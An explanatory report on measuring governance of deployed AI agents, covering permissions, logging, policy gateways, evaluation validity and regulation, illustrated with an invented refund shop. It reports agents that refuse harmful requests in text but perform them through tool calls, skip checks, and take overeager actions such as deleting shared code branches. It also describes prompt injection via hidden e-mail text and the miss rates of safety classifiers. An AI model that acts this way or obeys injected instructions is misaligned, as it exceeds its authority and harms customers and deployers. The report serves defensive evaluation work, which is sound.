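# Measuring governance criteria for deployed agentic AI: risk controls, observability and security

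## What is a deployed AI agent, and what does it mean to measure its governance?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out with tools to reach a goal, with limited human intervention. While a chatbot on a shop's website can explain the returns policy, an agent can read a complaint, find the order and refund the customer. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in insurance underwriting, where AIG and Allianz have announced deployments. Governance covers the rules for what an agent may do and the arrangements for enforcing them. Measuring governance means turning a claim like "this agent is under control" into quantities that an outsider can check.

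Methods for measuring agent governance are new. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts and leaders from industry and government ranked the most important work still to do. Permission frameworks for agents came third, auditing protocols seventh and a risk-management framework for agents tenth. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for firms that sell such services.

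### The parts of an agent

Consider an invented shop. Its agent reads customer e-mails, looks up orders, issues refunds of up to $200 and passes the rest to staff. It handles 10,000 requests a month. (All figures for the shop are invented too.)

The agent is built around a large language model, which takes in and produces text but cannot move money by itself. The surrounding software sends the model the e-mail and the shop's standing instructions. When the model requests a tool, the software runs it and returns the result, repeating this until the case closes. The tools are functions in other systems, such as "search orders" or "issue refund". Memory carries information from one step or conversation to the next, such as the fact that this customer complained in March. Permissions determine which records the agent's account can open and how much it can pay. The Australian Signals Directorate's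 *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which cyber agencies from five countries wrote together, includes much the same parts in its definition. The legal site Mondaq's summary of Singapore's framework also lists the instructions as a separate part.

These parts rarely come from one organisation. A developer builds the model or the software, and a deployer puts the agent to use. In this example, an AI company trained the model, a vendor sells the customer-service package, and the shop is the deployer. The shop writes the refund policy, grants the permissions and holds the payment records. The model's developer may have tested it on thousands of harmful requests without knowing about the shop's $200 limit, so those results don't show whether the agent will keep to that limit.

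### Why checking the answers is not enough

An evaluator can judge a chatbot by reading what it writes, but an agent's actions may not match its text. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models and found cases in all of them where the model refused a harmful request in its text but carried it out through a tool call. Even with instructions that stressed safety, 219 such cases remained.

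Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured a related gap between what models refuse in chat and what they do with tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law, and put each request to a model once in plain chat and twice with tools available, such as one for wire transfers. Twenty fixed rules then checked the tool calls for forbidden actions. Of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe call under ordinary prompting, depending on the model. The five models were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, well behind the current frontier. The prompts with tools also named the tools, so some of the gap may come from the wording. The lowest rate, 10%, may also make that model look safer than it is, because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was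 unsafe.

A correct outcome can also hide a skipped check. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline that allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. A customer says the booking was made this morning, and the agent cancels it without looking up the date. If the customer told the truth, the database ends up in the right state, and a benchmark that compares final states records a success. Across six models, *Near-Miss* found such skipped checks in 8–17% of the runs that changed data. The refund agent would make the same mistake if it took a customer's word that a parcel never came.

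Prompt injection is a more direct attack, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads so that the agent acts for the attacker. An e-mail to the shop might contain a line in white type stating that a manager has already approved the refund. Testers often report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. Least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs, limits the damage when an attempt succeeds. For example, the refund agent's account should not be able to change prices or export the customer list.

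To find out what an agent did, someone has to read its trace, the ordered record of one run with its inputs, model calls, tool calls, results and approvals. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn built a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks traces against them, because benchmarks that score only outcomes can miss unsafe tool use. Checking each step separately can also miss violations. Kurady and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent with a limit of $100 per purchase and $250 per day. If it makes three $90 purchases in one day, each passes its own check, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit.

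### From criterion to threshold

A governance criterion is a property that an organisation, standard or law requires of an agent. One example is "the agent must not exceed its authority", which nobody can measure as written. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a review of 24 recent sources, explains that evaluation covers whether outcomes were good and governance covers what is permissible, but neither identifies which concrete actions an obligation applies to or how to prove compliance later. In *AGENTSAFE*, Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025) propose to close this gap by tying each risk to a control, a test, a metric and an audit record. A simple version of the chain runs from criterion to control, metric, evidence and threshold.

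**Criterion.** The shop first has to define the agent's authority. A limit of $200 could apply per payment, per order or per customer. Ambiguity like this makes measurements unreliable in practice. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identifies seven tasks, out of 50 in a benchmark of airline agents, where the policy did not determine a single right answer. When the maintainers revised the benchmark, they permitted a workaround in one task and refused it in another under the same clause. An agent can fail such a test by following a reading the rule allows. In this example, the shop sets the limit at $200 per order, unless a member of staff approves more.

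A **control** is a technical or organisational safeguard for meeting a criterion. The shop's payment service rejects any single refund above $200, and the agent has instructions to forward larger claims.

**Metric.** A metric is a defined quantity that serves as evidence that a control works or that the agent meets a criterion. For the shop's $200 refund limit, a useful metric takes the orders on which customers sought more than $200 in total and measures the share on which the agent paid past the limit without approval. Counting single payments above $200 would always give zero, because the payment service blocks them. But a customer might write twice about one order and get $150 for a coat and then $120 for boots, $270 in all. The two payments may sit in different traces, so the shop has to join them by order number. Suppose customers sought more than $200 on 400 orders in a month and the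 agent overpaid on 12. The rate is 3%. Dividing by all 10,000 requests would lower it to 0.12%, because that total includes thousands of requests in which the limit never mattered. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) avoids this kind of shift by fixing the denominator in advance from the task, regardless of how the run ended.

The 12 cases come from the payment ledger and are matched with staff approvals and traces. A summary written by the agent would be a poor substitute for these records.

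The shop also has to set a threshold beforehand for the result it will accept. Software can enforce a spending limit exactly, so zero violations is a reasonable threshold, and 12 cases exceed it. The remedy is to make the payment service add up refunds per order. A rule like "refund only damaged goods" takes judgement, so a threshold of zero makes less sense and the shop has to choose an error rate it will accept.

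### Four kinds of evidence

The ledger is only one place to look. Evidence about an agent comes in four kinds, and they answer different questions.

| Evidence | In the refund example | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Refund policy, risk assessment | That someone set a limit and took responsibility for it | Whether any software enforces it |
| Inspected settings | The limit in the payment service, the permissions on the agent's account | That the control exists in the live system on the day of inspection | Whether the control covers every route to a refund, or is still there next week |
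| Tests | Staged e-mails that ask for too much, some with injected instructions | How agent and controls respond to cases that real customers seldom present | How they respond to cases the testers did not think of |
| Observation in use | A month of traces and payments | What the agent did with real customers | What it would do in situations that did not arise, or anything missing from the records |

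Established assessment practice uses somewhat different groupings. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, guidance from the US standards institute on checking security controls, lists the methods as examine, interview and test. "Examine" covers both reading a document and checking whether a mechanism is configured correctly. Separating those two is useful for agents, because a policy can include a limit that no setting enforces.

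PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing listed companies' financial controls, also ranks evidence. From weakest to strongest, the order is inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance of the control. Observation here means watching people work, which is weaker evidence than a full record of live use. Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. By that standard, a vendor's answers to a security questionnaire are weak evidence, however detailed.

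Re-performance works very well for the payment service, because a tester can send it a $270 refund and see whether it refuses. It is less suited to the model because, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn, identical prompts can lead to different actions and agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. One successful repeat is therefore stronger evidence that a hard limit in software works than that an instruction in a prompt does.

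### Design and operation

The PCAOB distinguishes between a control's design and its operation. The design is effective if the control would meet its objective when competent people with the right authority operate it as prescribed. The control operates effectively if it worked that way in practice over a period. Reports that service companies give their customers use the same distinction. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What is SOC 1?* (2025), a Type 1 report on financial controls examines design at one point in time, while a Type 2 report also covers operation, typically over six to twelve months.

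An experiment by Im shows how far the design of safeguards can diverge from their effect. Simulated airline and retail agents made forbidden changes to a database in 11.1% of runs without safeguards. Im then added three: a model that checked the evidence before each change, a step that sent rejected changes back to the agent for correction, and a stop that handed unresolved cases to a human. The safeguards produced no statistically significant reduction in forbidden changes, although a reviewer of the design would probably have approved them. In the runs that Im traced, the checking model rejected valid requests because the digest of evidence it received lacked the order status and the customer's authentication.

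A control can also work as designed and still not help. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, assessors determine whether a control is implemented correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome. If a fraudster opens 50 accounts at the shop and claims $190 on each, the $200 limit holds every time, but the shop still loses $9,500.

The PCAOB standard does not specify how long a control must work before anyone relies on it, though a longer test period provides more evidence. An individual control can be effective despite some deviations, and it takes less evidence to conclude that a control fails than that it works. Agents complicate this because a new model version or one extra sentence in the instructions can suddenly change their behaviour. Khan and colleagues use the term "static guardrail problem" for certifying a system once and then assuming that it remains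 compliant.

### Repeatable and valid

Any metric must be repeatable, so that measuring the same thing again gives the same result. It must also have construct validity, and people easily mistake repeatability for this. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines construct validity as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure.

Im ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations and had an AI judge, a model that reads the transcript and returns pass or fail, score each one twice. The judge's two verdicts matched 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with a known right answer, only 56.2% of the time. Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations according to whether the agent had handled the task correctly. With this sample weighted to represent the whole set, the benchmark's scoring matched the human labels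 in 82% of cases and the judge's in 58%. Nearly all the judge's errors were passes that should have been fails.

The labelled sample contained 11 conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a reservation that the policy protected. The judge could see the tool calls but passed all 11, and it still passed 10 when given the full transcript. A much stronger model in the same role passed 6. When it also had the policy document, it caught all 11 but failed most of the correct conversations. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the trace recorded one. The rule's perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because an unexpected change was part of the definition of these cases. The rule also requires someone to specify in advance which requests call for a change.

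Broad criteria gave the worst results. The two human labellers agreed on whether the agent had complied with policy in only 74% of cases, even after a meeting to align their criteria, and none of the four automatic methods did better than answering "compliant" every time. This is a reason to prefer narrow questions, such as whether the refunds on one order passed $200. But narrow questions can miss violations. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) raises the concern that a benchmark of "tool use" may sample only the behaviour that is easiest to score automatically, and the same concern applies to the shop's metric. An agent that refunds $150 to the wrong person has exceeded its authority, but the count of orders with refunds above $200 will not include that order.

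## Which criteria do governments and standards bodies set, and can they be tested?

The shop set its own criterion, a limit of $200 per order. Governments and standards bodies have also written criteria for agents, but most are advice. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, whose duties on logging, human oversight and security apply only from December 2027. Many requirements, binding or not, depend on a word like "minimum", "appropriate" or "comprehensive". Someone has to decide what that word means for a particular agent before an outsider can test the agent against the requirement.

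### Guidance that nobody has to follow

On May 1, 2026, six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes it as the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agentic AI. The guidance is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies that build, sell or run agents. The agencies advise them to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They don't define "low-risk" by an amount of money or data, so a shop has to judge for itself whether letting an agent issue refunds of up to $200 qualifies.

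The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs. In the agencies' example, a procurement agent has wide rights over financial systems, and an attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to it can approve payments.
- Design and configuration risks come from an insecure set-up, such as a permission check that runs once at start-up and never again.
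- Behaviour risks include agents that reach a goal in a way nobody intended. An agent with the goal of maximising a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data. One agent may invent a fact that the next agent accepts as true.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct which agent or design choice caused a wrong payment, often because the logs are in fragments.

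An assessor can find many privilege and configuration risks by inspecting the live system's settings. Behaviour and structural risks are harder to assess because they often appear only when the agent runs, and the agencies have little confidence in the available tests. They warn that existing evaluation methods may be sensitive to small changes in wording, vary by scenario and only partly reflect real conditions. They say these problems can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. They call for agent-specific evaluations, with benchmark data that covers new fields and realistic deployments. Until methods mature, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

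The agencies recommend testing in the meantime, including red teaming, in which testers stage attacks on the agent. But they don't specify how many attacks to stage or what result counts as a pass, so a deployer can truthfully report that it followed this advice after staging only ten attacks, even if the agent failed all of them.

The guidance creates no legal duty, but Crowell & Moring, a law firm, predicts that compliance expectations will rise and advises organisations to build defensible records of how they reduced the risks. Law firms sell this kind of help, but the reasoning is plausible because a court or customer could compare what the deployer did before an incident with what six government agencies had recommended.

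Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, developed by the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, has four dimensions and covers more than security. The digital ministry's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as the world's first framework to offer companies a comprehensive guide to deploying agents. Under the first dimension, organisations should assess and bound the risks before deployment, for example by choosing suitable tasks and limiting the agent's tools. Under the second, they should make people meaningfully accountable and set points at which a human has to approve an action. The third covers technical controls and processes throughout the agent's life, and the fourth covers the information and training that users need.

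The framework is more concrete about what to measure in testing. It advises testers to check whether the agent completes its task, follows the organisation's policies, calls the right tools with the right inputs and copes with errors. It also advises them to repeat the tests, and to test agents that work together both individually and as a group. The shop could turn each of these points into a metric, such as the share of refund calls that name the wrong order, but it would still have to decide what share is acceptable.

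According to Baker McKenzie (2026), an update to the framework on May 20, 2026 added best practices and real-world case studies on multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework applies to companies that buy their agents, as the shop did, as well as to those that build their own.

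OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, took a different approach in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* of December 2025. This is a list of threats:

1. hijacking of the agent's goal
2. misuse of tools
3. abuse of identity and privileges
4. weaknesses in the supply chain
5. unexpected execution of code
6. poisoning of memory and context
7. insecure communication between agents
8. cascading failures
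9. exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. rogue agents

Each entry comes with examples and countermeasures, so testers can use the list to plan attacks. The e-mail that sent the shop a false approval in white text belongs under goal hijacking. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners include the list in their further reading. If a vendor states that it "tested against the OWASP Top 10", a customer learns only which kinds of attack the vendor considered. The customer still needs to know how many attempts the vendor made, how strong they were and how many succeeded.

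### NIST's missing overlay for agents

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* of 2023 is also voluntary. It is separate from the institute's older *Risk Management Framework* for security controls. The AI framework groups an organisation's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", organisations choose metrics for their most significant risks and document the risks that they will not or cannot measure. NIST does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable. An assessor could confirm that the shop tracks overpaid orders and that someone reviews the figure, but could not use the framework to judge whether a rate of 3% is too high.

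In February 2026 NIST started two projects specifically on AI agents. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity. Another NIST centre published a concept paper on how an organisation can identify a particular agent, authorise it and trace its actions to someone responsible. If the refund agent shares one "customer service" login with three employees, the payment ledger can't show which of them issued a refund, so any count of the agent's violations is unreliable. Both projects started as plans and consultations, so they did not give assessors a requirement to test.

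The planned control overlays would come closer to one. *SP 800-53* is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, which US federal agencies must use for their own systems and companies can adopt voluntarily. Many of the controls contain blanks. For example, one requires an organisation to keep audit records for a period that the organisation defines. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as "fully-specified" sets of controls, enhancements and guidance produced by tailoring a standard baseline. An overlay for agents could select the controls that matter most for them and fill in some of the blanks.

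NIST has not yet published a control overlay for AI agents. Its August 2025 concept paper proposed overlays for generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and AI developers. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), has only an annotated outline for predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify, such as fraud scoring systems) and still lists both agent overlays as "proposed use cases". NIST last updated the page on October 20, 2026, and that version was still online on December 2.

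NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) gives some idea of where an agent overlay might start. It assumes that an organisation has already implemented the "moderate" baseline, a set of controls for systems whose failure could do serious harm. NIST invited suggestions for other approaches. If the agent overlays also assume this baseline, a small organisation will have to do a good deal of ordinary security work before it can use them.

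The project's name includes "Super Intelligence" because an executive order of September 29, 2026, directs US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". NIST renamed the project, previously called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, but did not change its earlier publications. Anyone looking for NIST's work on agents therefore has to search for both terms.

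The new name does not change which systems the term covers. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order defines SI using the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. Even a simple fraud score can be "SI" under this definition, although AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Giella found both "superintelligence" and "artificial intelligence" in use on federal websites, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep "artificial intelligence". Giella also mentions newer federal guidance on AI compliance from the administration's Super Intelligence Task Force.

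### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act binds private companies. According to Cooley, it also applies to companies outside the EU if they place AI on the EU market or if people in the EU use their systems' outputs. Its duties on logging, oversight and security cover "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law. Others have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education, credit or law enforcement. The Act divides the duties between the deployer and the "provider", the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name.

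Article 12 requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime, and these logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation. Article 26 requires the deployer to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to interpret its output, override it and stop the system. The deployer must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not specify how many bad actions an overseer must catch for the oversight to count as effective.

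Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must withstand attempts by outsiders to alter its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses, and such attempts seem to include prompt injection. The article sets no maximum attack success rate. For accuracy, however, the provider must declare the level and the metric in the instructions for use. Anyone with access to the system can test the declared figure by measuring the accuracy themselves.

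None of these duties applies yet. They are in Sections 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which apply to Annex III systems from December 2, 2027, according to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Other parts of the Act already apply.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Original date, if postponed | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
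| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2, 2025; new bans from December 2, 2026 | | Yes |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | August 2, 2025 | | Yes |
| Disclosure that a person is dealing with AI | August 2, 2026 | | Yes |
| High-risk duties, Annex III uses | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2026 | No |
| High-risk duties, AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 | August 2, 2027 | No |

The postponement resulted largely from missing tests. The Act relies on harmonised standards, technical documents in which European standards bodies set out how a company can meet the law, and these were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the dates, acknowledges that delays to the standards and to national assessment arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to Cooley, companies would have had to demonstrate compliance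 without finalised benchmarks.

The refund agent is probably not high-risk, because Annex III does not list shop refunds. If the shop serves EU customers, the more immediate concern is the disclosure rule, which generally requires that customers be told they are dealing with an AI system. But the vendor's marketing could change the agent's classification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) covers systems that providers present as suitable for a wide range of work. If the provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats them as part of the system's purpose and classifies the system as high-risk, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements promote it. So a vendor that sells its package as "one agent for every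 job in your company" may have the duties that apply to high-risk systems, even if this shop uses the agent only for refunds.

Deployers can also take on the provider's duties, as the shop would if it used its refund agent on job applications in a way that made the system high-risk. Dividing the work among several small agents would probably not avoid this, because, as Arthur Cox notes, the Commission's draft guidelines assess complex and agentic systems as a whole. The guidelines will not be binding even in final form, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

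### Least privilege and logging in five texts

Least privilege and logging appear in most of these texts, so they are useful for comparing how exact the wording is. The table quotes or condenses the main passages.

| Text | Least privilege | Logging |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and partners | "Limit privileges of AI agents to the minimum required for its task" | "Comprehensive" logs, with tool use in readable form; agents cannot write to the logs |
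| Singapore's framework | Only the minimum tools and data that the task requires | Choose what to log according to the purpose of monitoring, with high-risk actions first |
| *SP 800-53* | Only the access necessary for assigned tasks | Each record shows the type of event, time, place, source, outcome and identities involved; the organisation sets how long to keep it |
| OWASP's *Top 10* | A separate permission profile for each tool; short-lived permissions for each task | A tamper-proof log of all tool calls |
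| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No express rule; security measures must suit the circumstances and risks | Automatic recording of relevant events; deployers keep logs for at least six months |

Nearly all the texts that mention least privilege tie it to the agent's task, which the deployer defines. A shop can argue that its agent needs the full customer list if the task is "handle customer service", but not if it is "refund up to $200 on an existing order". An outsider can test for excess access only after the shop has written the task down, and two assessors working from different task descriptions could reach opposite verdicts on the same account.

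Some of the Five Eyes agencies' more detailed recommendations avoid this problem. The agencies recommend that agents be unable to change their own privileges. A tester can use an agent's account to try to raise the agent's refund limit and see whether the system refuses. The agencies also recommend keeping a registry of trusted agents and denying access to any agent not listed in it. A tester can remove a test agent from the registry, have it request an order record, and see whether the system refuses. Both tests have a yes-or-no result, and the tester does not need to know what the agent is for.

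The agencies also advise deployers to issue credentials only at the moment of use for "high-impact or privileged actions". A tester can easily check whether a credential expires, but the recommendation is inexact because someone must first decide whether an action such as a $200 refund is high-impact. For the related question of which actions need human approval, the agencies do specify that the system's designers or operators decide, never the agent itself.

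The logging rules in *SP 800-53* are the easiest to test. An assessor can take 50 refunds from the payment ledger, find the matching log entries and check each for the six facts. If 47 entries have all six, the result is 94%, and another assessor with the same sample should get the same figure. The AI Act's six-month threshold is also clear, at least for a system that has been running that long. An assessor can ask for the logs of a day five months ago and see whether the deployer has them. An assessor can also easily test whether an agent can write to its own logs by having it try to delete an entry in a test copy of the system.

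A criterion such as "comprehensive" is much harder for an assessor to test. The AI Act's rule that a system should record the events relevant to identifying risks is similarly hard to test, because the provider has to work out in advance which events those will be. Singapore's advice to start from the purpose of monitoring helps a deployer design its logs, but a deployer whose purpose is modest can use it to justify recording little.

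A criterion that is easy to test can still miss what matters about an agent. *SP 800-53* applies to all kinds of information systems, not just agents. The refund agent's log entry could satisfy all six points by showing that its account paid $150 on a certain order at 2:02 p.m. and that the payment succeeded, without showing which sentence in the customer's e-mail led to the refund. The Five Eyes agencies also recommend monitoring prompts, memory and internal reasoning, which would help explain the decision, but it is much harder to check whether a deployer has recorded enough of these.

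### How exact should a requirement be?

Governments and standards bodies have good reasons to leave the wording open. The same texts have to cover a shop where an agent refunds coats and a hospital where an agent reads medical records. A fixed limit on access that suited the shop would probably be too loose for the hospital, and one that suited the hospital could make the shop's agent useless. An exact rule about logs, such as a duty to record everything, could also make oversight worse. The Five Eyes agencies point out that agents produce very large logs, often repetitive and loosely structured, in which people struggle to find the meaningful signals.

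Another reason is that the tests are immature, and this is probably the strongest reason for criteria about behaviour and attacks. Suppose a regulator required an attack success rate below 1%. If the result depends heavily on how testers phrase the attacks, a vendor could pass by choosing mild ones, and the official threshold would make a weak result look authoritative. The agencies' doubts about current evaluations suggest that this would happen often. This reason is much weaker for settings and logs, because assessors can already get clear answers about them.

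Compliance costs also matter, especially for small firms. The AI Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council changed this to a duty to take measures that support its development, partly because the stricter duty burdened smaller companies. But the change reduced what an outsider can test. An assessor could in principle have tested the shop's employees on what the refund agent can and cannot do under the old wording, whereas now evidence that the shop ran a course may be enough, even if the employees learned little from it.

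The main objection to flexible wording is that deployers decide for themselves what counts as compliance. Two shops can both claim to follow least privilege even if one shop's agent can read only a single order and the other's can export every customer's address. A buyer can't see that difference from the claims alone. A regulator also has trouble enforcing an "appropriate" level of security against a company that sincerely considers its own level appropriate.

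Flexible wording can also burden companies. According to Cooley, industry was among those who raised concerns about the AI Act's timetable, when companies faced broad duties without the standards that would show how to meet them. A company in that position may spend heavily and still not know whether it complies. These concerns suggest that loose rules don't always benefit business, although some companies may simply have wanted more time.

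*SP 800-53* leaves the retention period for records blank and requires each organisation to fill it in. NIST's companion guide, *SP 800-53A*, has assessors check separately whether the organisation has defined the period and whether it keeps its records that long. This partly solves the problem of testing a flexible requirement, because the deployer chooses the period and an outsider can then check its records against that choice.

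The shop could fill in its own blanks in the same way. It might write that the agent can read orders from the past 12 months and issue refunds on them, but cannot export customer records or change its own permissions. It might also write that the shop keeps a record of every tool call for six months. An assessor could test each part in an afternoon. Passing would not show that the values are strict enough, since the shop could also have passed by promising to keep records for only seven days. NIST could use an overlay to propose values for agents in general, and private standards such as AIUC-1 also set requirements from outside. Until a deployer adopts one of these, its written values at least let a customer or regulator see how strict they are.

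## How are risk controls measured?

Once the shop has written down what its refund agent may do, it can measure whether its controls keep the agent within those limits. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a conceptual model of governance software, reduces the control of an agent to what the agent can do, when it needs approval and how people can stop it. Most of the metrics are simple shares or times, but it is usually hard to find the complete list of items needed to calculate a share.

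### Owners and permissions

An organisation can't control agents it doesn't know about. Suppose the shop's inventory lists 10 agents, and 9 of them (90%) have a named owner who answers for the agent and can switch it off. If employees have connected five more agents to the order system without telling anyone, the true figure is 9 of 15, or 60%. A tester should build the list from other sources, such as login accounts, software bills and records of calls to AI models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a textbook by Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), suggests that boards track the share of accounts used by software that have both an owner and an expiry date. The tester should also contact the listed owners, because some may have left the company.

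The tester compares the permissions granted to the agent with those it used. If the refund agent's account has 40 permissions and the logs show it used 12 in 90 days, the other 28, or 70%, look unneeded. The shop can remove most of them, but it should check the list first, because the agent might need one only during a product recall, and none may have occurred in those 90 days. The 12 used permissions may also include some the agent should not have. If an attacker tricked it into exporting the customer list, the export permission would still count as used.

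The percentage also counts all permissions equally. The shop could remove 27 harmless ones, keep the unused right to raise the refund limit, and report that only 8% of the remaining permissions (1 of 13) are unused. A list of the dangerous permissions would be more informative.

### Does every action pass a check?

An enforcement point is software that sits between an agent and its tools and can block a call. In *AAGATE*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose a platform in which every outside action goes through one gateway and the network blocks all other routes. Darapaneni and colleagues measure how well such an arrangement works by comparing the enforcement point's log with the log of tool calls. Their illustrative target is at least 98%.

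Suppose the shop's payment ledger lists 3,000 refunds in a month and the gateway recorded a decision for 2,940 of them. The shop meets the 98% target, but 60 refunds went out unchecked, and an attacker who finds out how they bypassed the gateway can use the same method. The ledger is a better denominator than the agent's own log because a refund that bypassed the gateway may also be missing from that log.

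Darapaneni and colleagues also show a dashboard of illustrative data they generated, in which coverage rises from 57% to 99% over two years while incidents fall from 2.6 to 0.5 per 100,000 actions. Because the data are not real observations, they aren't evidence that better coverage reduces incidents.

### How a policy check decides on one tool call

The same textbook includes code for a policy check. If the refund agent requests a $150 refund, the gateway holds the call while the code examines six things:

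1. **Identity.** The agent has a verified identity, a credential that lasts at most 15 minutes, and a task number that matches its assignment.
2. **Delegation.** A record names the person for whom the agent acts, and the record has not expired.
3. **Rights.** The record permits the "issue refund" tool and this class of action. If another agent passed on the task, it held the same tool rights itself.
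4. **Destination.** If the call sends anything outside the organisation, the recipient is on an approved list.
5. **Budget.** The task has enough steps and money left.
6. **Consequences.** The instruction came from a trusted source, the action can be undone, and its value is below the threshold for that class.

The gateway runs a call if all six conditions hold. It can send a permitted but consequential call to a human, and it refuses the rest. It records every decision, including refusals.

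Darapaneni and colleagues ran the policy on 84 combinations of action type, value and source of instruction. It allowed 7, sent 42 to review and denied 35. Each combination counts once, however common it is in practice, so these counts don't predict the shares in real traffic. The code also gave the expected result in all 12 test cases, which shows that it follows the policy but not that the policy prevents harm.

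The shop could not adopt this policy unchanged. The policy treats every payment as irreversible, so staff would have to review all 3,000 refunds a month. The shop would probably let refunds up to $200 through without review. It would also have to decide how the software labels customers' e-mails, because the policy forbids irreversible actions based on instructions in text the agent retrieved. If a refund request counts as such an instruction, the gateway denies every refund. If the software instead names the shop's standing instructions as the source, an e-mail with a false approval in white text may pass as routine. The textbook acknowledges that the check depends on truthful labels.

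A check on single calls can also miss harm that builds up across several, as with the shop's $150 and $120 refunds on one order. To catch such patterns, *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes allowing an action only if the evidence that the agent can act correctly exceeds an estimate of hidden risk by a safety margin. The estimate draws on changes in the agent's behaviour, unequal treatment of groups and patterns across actions. The paper leaves a quantitative evaluation to later work.

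Deployers can attach checks at other points. QCon AI's *From Intent to Enforcement* (2026), the programme entry for a conference talk, describes an open specification for checks on user input, model calls, tool calls and final output.

### The two error rates

Fixed rules give consistent answers, but many harmful actions are hard to describe in a rule. For such cases, the "auto mode" of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, uses a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, the software applies explicit rules first and automatically approves read-only actions and edits in the working folder. The classifier checks everything else. It does not receive the agent's text or tool results, so an attacker can't manipulate it directly through a web page. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and tries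 another way.

Such a check can let a harmful action through or block a legitimate one. gu-log (2026) reports how often each error happened in Anthropic's tests on 10,000 real tool calls, 52 real "overeager" actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. Overeager actions go beyond what the user intended. In one example from Anthropic, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of shared code.

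| Test | Harmful actions let through | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions, first stage only | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Real actions, full check | 17% | 0.4% |
| Synthetic data theft, first stage only | 1.8% | |
| Synthetic data theft, full check | 5.7% | |

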